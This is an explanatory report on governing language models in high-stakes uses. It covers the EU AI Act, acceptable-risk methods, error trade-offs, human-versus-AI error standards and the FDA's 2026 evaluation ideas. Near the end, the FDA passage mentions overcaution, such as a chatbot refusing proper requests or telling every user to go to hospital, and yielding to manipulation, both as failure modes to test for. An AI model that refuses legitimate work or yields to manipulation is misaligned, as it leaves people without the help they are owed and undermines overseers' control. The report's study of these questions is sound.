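# Governing language models in high-stakes settings: acceptable risk, fairness and meaningful human control

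## High-stakes language models and the people who decide about them

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large collections of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Hospitals, courts, law firms, employers and welfare offices use products built on these models to summarise records, answer questions, draft documents and recommend decisions. Governing these products means deciding how often they may be wrong, what treating people fairly requires, and what a human must be able to do about their output. Legislators, regulators, professional bodies, buyers and judges each decide part of this, at different times and with different powers.

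A use is high-stakes when an error can do severe harm, when the harm is hard to reverse, or when it falls on people who cannot check the output. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked cases for companies, describes a chatbot that reads messages to an emergency mental health service and sorts them by urgency. If it wrongly ranks a suicidal person as able to wait, that person may die before anyone corrects the error, and they cannot see the ranking themselves. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* describes a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases. The harm there is usually milder, because the sums are modest and an appeal may be possible. But a litigant without a lawyer would find it hard to notice that the draft applied the wrong rule, and the state will still enforce the result.

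### Why rules for ordinary software fit badly

A conventional program that calculates a drug dose takes a weight and an age and returns a number. A tester can list the permitted inputs, compare the results with a formula, and expect the same inputs to give the same result each time.

A tester of a language model has no such list. A user can type anything, in any language, and may not mention the important fact until the fourth sentence. The reply is free text that somebody has to read and judge. Answers also vary between runs. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. A different choice early on can change the rest of the answer, so two patients who describe their symptoms in identical words may get different advice. Developers can turn the randomness down, which makes answers more repeatable but no more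 likely to be true.

Language models also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent but false statements, such as a citation to an invented court case. Training teaches a model what text of a given kind looks like, and a citation to an invented case looks like a real one, with two parties, a court and a year. A reader who would catch a clumsy mistake can miss a hallucination because the writing shows no sign of the error. Many products now search a database before answering and link to what they find, which helps, but the model can still misreport a genuine document.

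The last difficulty is that a firm selling software to hospitals often rents the language model inside it from another company, which can update or retire the model on its own schedule. Existing test results then describe a version that is no longer used with patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's main AI law, acknowledges part of this problem by listing "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack.

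These points make it important to distinguish the model from the deployed product. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, legally, a model is a component and becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In practice, those parts include standing instructions to the model, the documents it can search, filters on its output, and the screen on which a nurse or clerk reads the answer. The same model can be used in both a homework helper and a crisis chatbot. Its score on a medical exam therefore gives a hospital fairly little information about the chatbot, whose safety also depends on when it hands a case to a nurse (escalation) and whether a nurse is available to take it. The organisation that puts the product on the market is the provider, and the one that uses it in its own work is the deployer, although a hospital that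 builds a tool for its own use is both.

### False positives and false negatives

A system that sorts people into two groups can be wrong in two ways. A false positive flags something that is not there, and a false negative misses something that is. In the invented example below, a triage chatbot handles 1,000 messages, 50 of them from people in real danger.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
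|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 45 | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The chatbot is right 900 times out of 1,000, or 90%. A system that flagged nobody would be right 95% of the time but miss all 50 people in danger, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when serious cases are rare. The table also shows that the chatbot misses 10% of the people in danger (5 of 50) and that about two in three of its alarms are false (95 of 140). A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the chatbot flags messages on weaker signs of danger, it will miss fewer people but send staff more false alarms, until the staff are too busy to answer the real ones.

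Which error is worse depends on who bears it. In a system that looks for benefit fraud, a false positive stops an honest claimant's payments, while a false negative costs public money. Much of what language models write does not fit the categories of false positive and false negative. A summary of a medical record may leave out an allergy and invent a diagnosis in the same paragraph. Before anyone can set an acceptable error rate for summaries, someone has to decide what counts as one error and whether the omission and the invention are equally serious.

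### Who decides, and when

Product regulators act before sale. For medical devices, the regulator is a body such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States or, in the EU, a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. It can demand test results and technical documents, narrow the purpose for which the maker may sell the device, or reject the device. Authorities can also order corrections and recalls after sale. Whether regulators have authority over a product depends heavily on its stated purpose, so a medical regulator may never have reviewed a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own phone.

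Professional bodies license people, so their rules cover a doctor whatever software she has on her phone. A medical council or a bar association can require its members to understand the tools they use, check the output and protect confidential information, and it can suspend those who do not. These duties apply every working day, but disciplinary action usually starts with a complaint. It is also limited to members of the profession, so a bar association has no authority over the company that made the software.

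Deployers can set conditions during procurement. Before signing a contract, a hospital or court service can insist on a trial with its own records, advance notice when the supplier changes the underlying model, access to logs, and a right to switch the product off. The deployer is often the only party able to examine the product as its own staff use it. A small clinic, however, may be unable to get such terms from a large supplier.

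Courts usually act last, after harm has occurred. They can award damages, penalise a lawyer who cites invented cases in a filing, or set aside an official's decision. Judges can rule only on the disputes brought to them, so they cannot order testing of products nobody has sued over, but their rulings show everyone else what care the law expects.

### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's attempt to set common rules for these uses in advance. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether someone lost a job or a benefit unfairly.

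The Act sorts AI systems into four categories of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and places detailed duties on high-risk systems. It sets transparency rules for a third group, which includes most chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. It places no obligations on the remaining systems. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while the Act was being drafted, that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group. A separate chapter regulates the developers of general-purpose models, which underlie most language products.

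A system becomes high-risk by one of two routes. The first runs through existing product law: the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, under a law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices come in this way. The second route is a list of uses in eight areas, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces:

- biometrics
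- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list's essential services category includes emergency patient triage and decisions on public benefits, including healthcare. The crisis chatbot falls into this category if it only sorts by urgency. If it also made a diagnosis, it would ordinarily come under medical device law and the first route.

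According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited things: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a human has already finished, detecting departures from past decision patterns, or preparing for an assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider makes the first judgement about whether a system is exempt, and must document that judgement and register the system.

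The Commission's worked cases show that small differences in a system's task can determine whether it is high-risk. A chatbot that answers a benefits official's legal questions about an applicant's eligibility is high-risk, while one that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. A system that summarises medical reports for an official who will grant or refuse healthcare benefits is also exempt, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition matters because, if nobody checks the reports, a summary that omits a diagnosis can determine the outcome just as surely as bad legal advice.

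The Act's high-risk category is thus narrower than what people ordinarily mean by high-stakes. The entry on justice covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It doesn't cover a research tool for a private law firm, so bar associations and courts are left to deal with invented citations in a lawyer's brief. Transcription of court hearings is also excluded because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, although the European Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. In health insurance, the Act lists pricing a policy as high-risk but not checking whether a claim is valid, even though a refused claim may matter far more to a sick person than the premium did.

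### What a high-risk system must do

Before sale, the provider must set up a risk management process that reduces residual risk (what remains after all safeguards) to an acceptable level. It must also examine its data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions for use, and make the system keep logs. The system must be designed so that people can oversee it and so that it is suitably accurate, robust and cybersecure. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, and registers most listed systems in an EU database. After sale, it must monitor performance, and a substantial modification can require a new assessment. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversight.

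For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among these uses, only biometric systems can involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor. A company that sells software for drafting judgments will therefore certify its own product, though authorities can still investigate afterwards. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A start-up that builds on an unrelated company's model normally answers to a national authority.

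### The timetable and the delay

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to start. It postponed those rules by sixteen months and the rules for regulated products by a year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates.

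| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including disclosure by chatbots; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
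| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The official reason is that the standards, national authorities and guidelines needed for compliance were not ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards, technical documents from the European standards bodies, to make them specific enough for engineers to follow. A provider that meets these standards is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest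 were still in development. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on what counts as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May.

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of this supporting material. The final text set fixed dates instead, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

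Critics objected to the amendment for opposite reasons. When the Commission announced the plan in November 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that some experts and members of the European Parliament regretted a retreat from rules barely a year old. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment missed a chance to fix it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only postponed the problem. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the delay, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The case for some delay is hard to dismiss given the missed deadlines, but applicants, patients and litigants must wait longer for the Act's protection and have only older law in the meantime.

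Some of them will have to wait beyond the dates in the table, because a high-risk system already lawfully on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. A provider that replaces the language model inside such a product will have to work out whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nothing in them changes.

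## What acceptable risk means and how it is set

No safeguard removes every error from a language model's output, so anyone who deploys a model in a clinic or a benefits office accepts some risk of harm. Regulators of mines, factories and power stations faced the same problem decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary of acceptable risk comes from them.

### Hazard, risk and tolerability

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will harm someone in a particular way. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the words this way in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how it regulates workplace dangers. A medical chatbot's tendency to invent drug doses is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often it invents one, how toxic the drug is, and whether a pharmacist reads the answer before the patient does. The risk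 left after the pharmacist's check is the residual risk.

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*). *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging severity by how many people are harmed, how gravely, and whether anyone can put the harm right, a measure taken from the United Nations' guidance on business and human rights. For example, stopping a benefit by mistake is serious for a family with no savings, but unlike a death it can be put right, because an official can pay the arrears.

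HSE also separates tolerable risk from acceptable risk. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly. A risk can be tolerable even if not everyone would agree to run it. HSE uses "broadly acceptable" for risks so low that they hardly add to those of ordinary life. Writers on AI mostly use "acceptable" for both, meaning a level of possible harm that a responsible body has decided people may face in return for the expected benefits.

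### Why an error rate is not a risk

Suppose a health service is choosing between two triage tools for its telephone line.

| Per 1,000 calls | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless over-referrals | 20 | 5 |
| Missed emergencies | 0 | 5 |
| Total errors | 20 | 10 |

Tool B makes half as many errors as Tool A but is clearly more dangerous. Tool A wastes some appointments. If one in 20 missed emergencies ends in a death that prompt care would have prevented, Tool B leads to one such death in every 4,000 calls.

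Over-referrals are harmless only while the clinic has room for them. *AI Mismatches* (2025) cites a sepsis prediction model from the software company Epic. The model failed partly because its many false alarms gave clinicians alert fatigue. A complete comparison of the two tools would have to include the patients who wait longer because Tool A refers others unnecessarily.

The error rate also depends on what the tester counts as an error. *Paper to Pixels* describes CANDO, a computer vision tool that scores tests for unilateral neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice one side of space. When the researchers counted only fully correct scores, accuracy ranged from about 75% to 97% across the tests. When they allowed a deviation of up to 2.5% of the maximum score, the lowest accuracy rose to about 95%. When they counted correct diagnoses instead, accuracy was 93%. A vendor might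 quote any of these figures to a hospital. The same article summarises a proposal by Cabitza and colleagues for setting a minimum acceptable accuracy, based on how critical the task is, how well humans do it, and how much error clinical practice can tolerate. Human performance can be measured, but someone has to judge how critical the task is and how much error is tolerable.

### Ways of setting a level

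One way to decide what risk is acceptable is to look at the risks a society already runs. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr tried to measure how much benefit people had historically received in return for accidental deaths from technology. He reasoned that society arrives at an acceptable balance by trial, error and correction, so the record of past accidents and benefits should show what people are prepared to accept. The weakness of this method, known as revealed preferences, is that people may have put up with a risk because they had no choice or did not know about it. Starr himself warned that authorities and dogma can influence public acceptance of involuntary risks. The method also needs a long record, but a language model may be in use for only a few months before its developer replaces it. Patients and claimants would also suffer from the model's mistakes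 during any period of trial and error.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, grouped the methods for deciding what risk is acceptable into professional judgement, precedent and formal analysis. A panel of emergency doctors who decide how many emergencies a triage tool may miss are using professional judgement. They know what a missed heart attack does to a patient, but their training gives them no special authority over how much risk the patient should run. A health service that requires the tool to do no worse than its present telephone line is relying on precedent, as Starr did, and will carry over any faults in that line. Formal analysis estimates the probability and value of each outcome, then adds up the values weighted by their probabilities.

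The most common kind of formal analysis weighs risks and costs against benefits. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, thinks this is very likely the economic method most used in the United States to judge technologies, from gas terminals to food dyes. She blames its bad results on the biases of the people who use it. That seems a fair defence of the arithmetic, but even an unbiased analyst has to make value judgements. HSE admits, for example, that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person.

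British safety law avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on whether a further precaution is worth the burden. Duty-holders must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, as HSE explains, is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which concerned whether a mine operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it. However, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) explain in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, ALARP generally excuses a company only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

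With Tool B, suppose a nurse could reread each call for £3 and would catch four of the five missed emergencies. That is £3,000 per 1,000 calls, or £750 for each emergency caught, and a health service could hardly refuse to pay it. If a consultant then had to review every call at £200 to find the fifth, catching that one emergency would cost £200,000. The service would have a much better case for refusing to pay for this second review, although it would have to make that case openly.

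HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. HSE gives numerical boundaries between the regions for risks of death.

| Boundary | Individual risk of death per year |
|---|---|
| Limit of the tolerable, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
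| Limit of the tolerable, for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable, for both | 1 in a million |

HSE describes these numbers as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them and the public usually objects to a hazard long before it becomes that dangerous. The numbers grew out of the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry's 1986 report recommended guidelines on tolerable risk and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

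HSE's limits should not be applied directly to a medical tool, because they concern danger that an industry adds to people's lives. Someone who calls Tool B once a year runs a 1 in 4,000 risk of dying from a missed emergency, which is over the limit for the public. But the caller may already be ill, and might run a greater risk with an overworked human operator or with no telephone line at all. The limits also cover only deaths, so they can't be used to assess harms such as a wrongly refused benefit or an unfair judgment.

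For most hazards, HSE starts with good industry practice, which it expects controls to match whatever the risk estimates show. It turns to fresh analysis when good practice is missing or inadequate, as it often is for language models. The natural substitute is to compare the models with the people who do the work now.

### What Article 9 requires, and who judges

For high-risk systems, the amended text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both proper use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce those risks through design "as far as technically feasible", control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged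 to be acceptable". Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance.

The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and does not specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a crisis chatbot correctly flags a caller but the hospital has no nurse free to respond, the provider can warn about staffing but cannot fix the shortage through the chatbot's design.

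A dispute over the wording still affects how people read it. The Commission first proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the Act was a draft, thought this unworkable because a company can always add one more precaution. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers consider cost. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

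The final text of the EU AI Act took the phrase "as far as technically feasible" from Parliament's draft. It left out the word "reasonably", a provision on weighing precautions against a system's benefits, and a reference to involving outside experts and stakeholders. Article 9 provides for an "appropriate balance" in how providers implement their measures, which leaves some room for proportionality, but it does not mention benefits. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes a framework for proportional controls and calls for further official guidance.

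CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft harmonised standard (prEN 18228) meant to make this duty more specific, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It requires the provider to establish objective criteria, evaluate the residual risk against them, and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which it equates with accepted good practice rather than the newest research. An informative (non-binding) annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights. On this wording, two companies could set different limits for the same kind of triage tool and both comply, if each followed the process and could defend its criteria.

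The draft may still change. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), set a comment period from May to July, and DIN (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) scheduled the German public enquiry for 11 September to 11 November 2026.

So the provider judges whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object to the idea behind this arrangement in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, arguing that the EU has equated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. They think this rests on a simplistic view of trust and oversells what the law can do. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarises their complaint that, under the proposed Act, AI developers would end up deciding whether AI is trustworthy, when the people affected ought to take part.

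Fraser and Bello y Villarino also worry that a commercial provider has an interest in resolving doubtful points cheaply, and that if "state of the art" means what leading companies do, those companies can move the standard. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, a change they attribute to competition with OpenAI. They doubt that technical standards bodies can solve this problem, since industry insiders largely run them and few members have experience with human rights.

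There is a reasonable case for letting the provider decide first what risk is acceptable, since it knows the system best and no legislator could write one number that suits both a triage chatbot and a tool for marking exams. But for most of the uses listed in Annex III, nobody else has to agree before the product goes on sale. A hospital with enough bargaining power can partly make up for this by writing its own limit on missed emergencies into the contract.

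### The argument that a system better than humans should be deployed

Developers and some clinicians propose a more direct standard, under which a system is acceptable once it makes fewer errors than the people who do the job now.

1. Human professionals make errors at this task, and society lets them practise.
2. The system makes fewer errors at the task than they do.
3. If the system takes over, there will be fewer errors.
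4. Fewer errors mean less harm.
5. An organisation should choose the way of working that does less harm.
6. Therefore it should deploy the system.

Whether a system makes fewer errors than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm at a Copenhagen hospital that looked for knee osteoarthritis on X-rays. Its error rate was 13% when tested on outside data. Human readers in a controlled study had made errors on 10–14% of the same kind of decision, so the algorithm was better than some of them and worse than others. These error rates measure only disagreement with experts, who can disagree among themselves.

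Clinicians do not agree on the comparator either. For *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees. For a tool that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 52% said that AI must equal or beat the best dermatologist. For melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers, 38% said so. The difference makes sense, because a specialist gains little from a mediocre second opinion, while a patient in a remote town may have no specialist to see. The fairest comparator is usually the care that the patient would otherwise get, even if that is no care at all. Health regulators, including the FDA and the state of Utah, have to choose a comparator for particular products.

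Fewer errors don't necessarily mean less harm, because the remaining errors may be worse, as Tool B shows. People also seem to care about the kind of mistake. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI an average rating of 95 when it detected everybody, 66 when it missed people whom a human might plausibly have missed, and 53 when its misses were implausible. An implausible miss is a reason to doubt that staff can predict where the system will fail, which they need to do to guard against it. The lower rating may therefore not be just a prejudice, even though the person on the track is in equal danger either way.

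Triage nurses have different blind spots, so a patient whom one nurse misjudges may do better with the next. But if every clinic in a region uses the same model, a patient whose symptoms it misreads may get the same bad advice everywhere. Even if the model makes fewer errors overall, they could fall repeatedly on the same kind of case. Two participants in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, said that one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, but a systematic fault could be catastrophic. HSE likewise has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years, whatever the risk to each individual. A shared model also has an advantage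 over separate nurses, because a developer that finds a fault in it can correct it everywhere.

A lower total number of errors also doesn't show who bears them. A tool may make fewer mistakes overall but more among patients who write in a second language, and the hospital may keep the savings while patients bear the risk. Conversely, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi observe in *Risk within Reason* that extravagant precautions are likely when the people at risk do not share the cost of reducing it.

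Of the objections to using AI, lack of consent is the hardest to answer with better performance. *The AI doctor will see you now* reports that the members of the public who answered its questionnaire expected AI to make fewer mistakes than doctors, yet they did not see it as a replacement for doctors and would not want it to make decisions without considering their feelings. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 91% of patients wanted a radiologist to look at the scan after the computer, and only 15% would accept a highly certain AI as the sole decision-maker. Patients are entitled to refuse a safer treatment, and it is not obvious why they should not also be entitled to refuse an AI that reads scans more safely. Still, hospitals rarely ask patients which radiologist they would like, and they cannot get individual consent for every piece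 of software they use. Telling people about the tool, and offering a human alternative where one exists, seems a reasonable minimum.

### The cost of waiting

People who favour early deployment reply that all these objections ignore the harm done under the present arrangement. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society gives too much weight to risks of commission compared with risks of omission, and to the uncertain risks of frontier technologies. Newspapers will report a death caused by a chatbot, but usually not a death on a waiting list. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that the most beneficial systems, such as those that improve medical triage, may look the riskiest because they work where the stakes are high.

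Delay can do great harm. Suppose that the staff on a telephone line miss 8 emergencies per 1,000 calls and Tool B misses 5. On a line with 100,000 calls a year, each year of delay means 300 more missed emergencies and, on the earlier assumption, 15 more deaths, which anyone who insists on a perfect tool has to justify.

The same calculation can also favour waiting. If the vendor's figure came from easier cases and Tool B actually misses 12 per 1,000, an immediate launch adds 400 missed emergencies in the first year. Finding out which case applies requires measuring both the tool and the current staff on the line's own callers, with large samples because the errors are rare. The harm caused by waiting is a good reason to start measuring quickly, through a limited launch in which staff still take every call, but not to skip the measurement. The argument against waiting is strongest where the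 realistic alternative is no service, and very weak where competent staff already answer promptly.

### Do people demand more of AI than of humans?

After their algorithm misclassified the first patient on its first day of clinical use, Lenskjold and colleagues polled radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and other staff at a morning conference in February 2022. They asked how often humans, and then AI, could acceptably make mistakes in reporting knee osteoarthritis. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. By these standards, the algorithm's 13% error rate was unacceptable, as were the error rates of some human readers.

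The poll is weak evidence for a general double standard. It took place in one department, on an informal phone app, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers also excluded as an outlier one person who would have allowed humans 30% and AI 80%. Including that answer would raise the average for AI to about 8.4%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

Other studies had similar findings. The women in the Swedish interviews accepted mistakes by radiologists much more readily than mistakes by technology, because to err is human, and most of them expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, published in 2021, 64% of respondents wanted AI to perform better than the average specialist in screening, and 80% wanted this in decision support. Expectations may be falling slightly. Partridge and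 colleagues note that 63% of the dermatologists in that earlier survey wanted decision support at least as good as the best dermatologist, compared with 52% in their own. However, the samples were small, and only 16% of those invited answered the later survey. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found that people want much higher accuracy from AI tools at work than in private life, although it measured only stated preferences.

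A contrary result comes from patients who had to make trade-offs. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked members and subscribers of a British charity for people with macular disease, which damages central vision, to rank 13 ways of having their eye scans read. The options varied in the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), the speed of the result, whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and whether the reading was checked. They used the rankings of 181 people to calculate how much each feature mattered.

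| Feature | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 34% |
| Whether there was a second reader | 34% |
| Speed of result | 21% |
| Human or AI as first reader | 11% |

Patients showed no significant preference for a human over an AI as either first reader or checker, but they strongly disliked having no check. The respondents were unusually well-educated volunteers, and about half of those who began the survey did not finish it, so their views may not represent those of other patients.

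The results may differ from Copenhagen's because the studies asked different questions. Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff to name a tolerable error rate for a machine that had just surprised them, and suggest that fear of unknown errors could explain the low answer. Clinton and colleagues stated the error rate for each option, so respondents knew how often both the AI and the human would be wrong. If fear of unknown errors does explain the difference, some people who demand lower error rates mainly want evidence of what the rate is, and a hospital could provide it by measuring and publishing how often its own system is wrong. That would not satisfy the minority of Clinton's respondents who wrote that humans should make decisions about humans.

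## How health regulators set error standards

American health regulators have recently tried two ways of deciding how good a medical language model must be. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on how it might test such products before and after sale. Utah had already gone further in October 2025, when it signed an agreement that lets one company's AI renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor checking every decision and later without. Neither the FDA nor Utah has set a general maximum error rate.

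### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA released its paper on 18 August and invited comments until 19 October. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the paper, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and says it does not set out what evidence companies should submit. The agency also leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches discussed in the paper.

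Formal rules may be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies learned the agency's policy from its decisions on individual products.

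On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared a device containing a language model from UpDoc, a company whose AI follows up with patients between visits. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, the model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol operates underneath and a clinician supervises. Testers can check a fixed protocol much like ordinary software. The FDA's discussion paper deals with the harder case, in which the model composes the advice itself.

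### Activity and consequence

The FDA proposes to place each device function on a grid with two axes. The first axis is what the software does. At the lowest level, it gives information without urging action, such as a heart disease risk score. At the next level, it gives information that directs action, such as an instruction to seek emergency care. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the top level it acts alone. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

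The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes work together. Among systems that only give advice, those that suggest hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash rank low on the grid, while those that advise on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department or on how to adjust long-acting insulin rank high. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

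Some details would make the FDA's standards harder for a company to evade. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. A product for patients may rank higher than the same product for clinicians, because patients cannot check the answer. The FDA would also consider how a whole conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction to stop a drug. The agency would count excessive caution as a harm, so a chatbot could not pass by telling every user to go to hospital.

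Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, compares the grid to the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She reasons in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that as software becomes more autonomous, oversight falls and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. That is true, but the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. Two programs that advise on insulin would occupy the same square even if one made ten times as many mistakes as the other. The FDA can use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for, but the error rate has to come from tests.

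Covington points out that the FDA has not described how much scrutiny it would apply in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to its three existing classes of device. The agency also has not settled which health functions of a language model count as medical devices. This last question matters most to makers of general chatbots that answer medical questions, because a product that is not a device needs no clearance.

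### Examining a device as if it were a clinician

The FDA suggests assessing language models in a similar way to medical students, because nobody can list all the questions that users will type. Medical schools examine students' knowledge, watch them practise under supervision and then rely on later checks, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. For a language model, the examination would cover the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model.

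The first stage is benchmarking, or running the product through large sets of test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would choose those that suit the product's purpose and risk.

| Group | Element | Some of what a tester would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Slow escalation, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Yielding to manipulation, drifting off task, refusing proper requests |
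| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, failure to notice implausible values |
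| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Wording that is hard to follow, coercive or likely to encourage over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Different answers on repeated runs or to a rephrased question |
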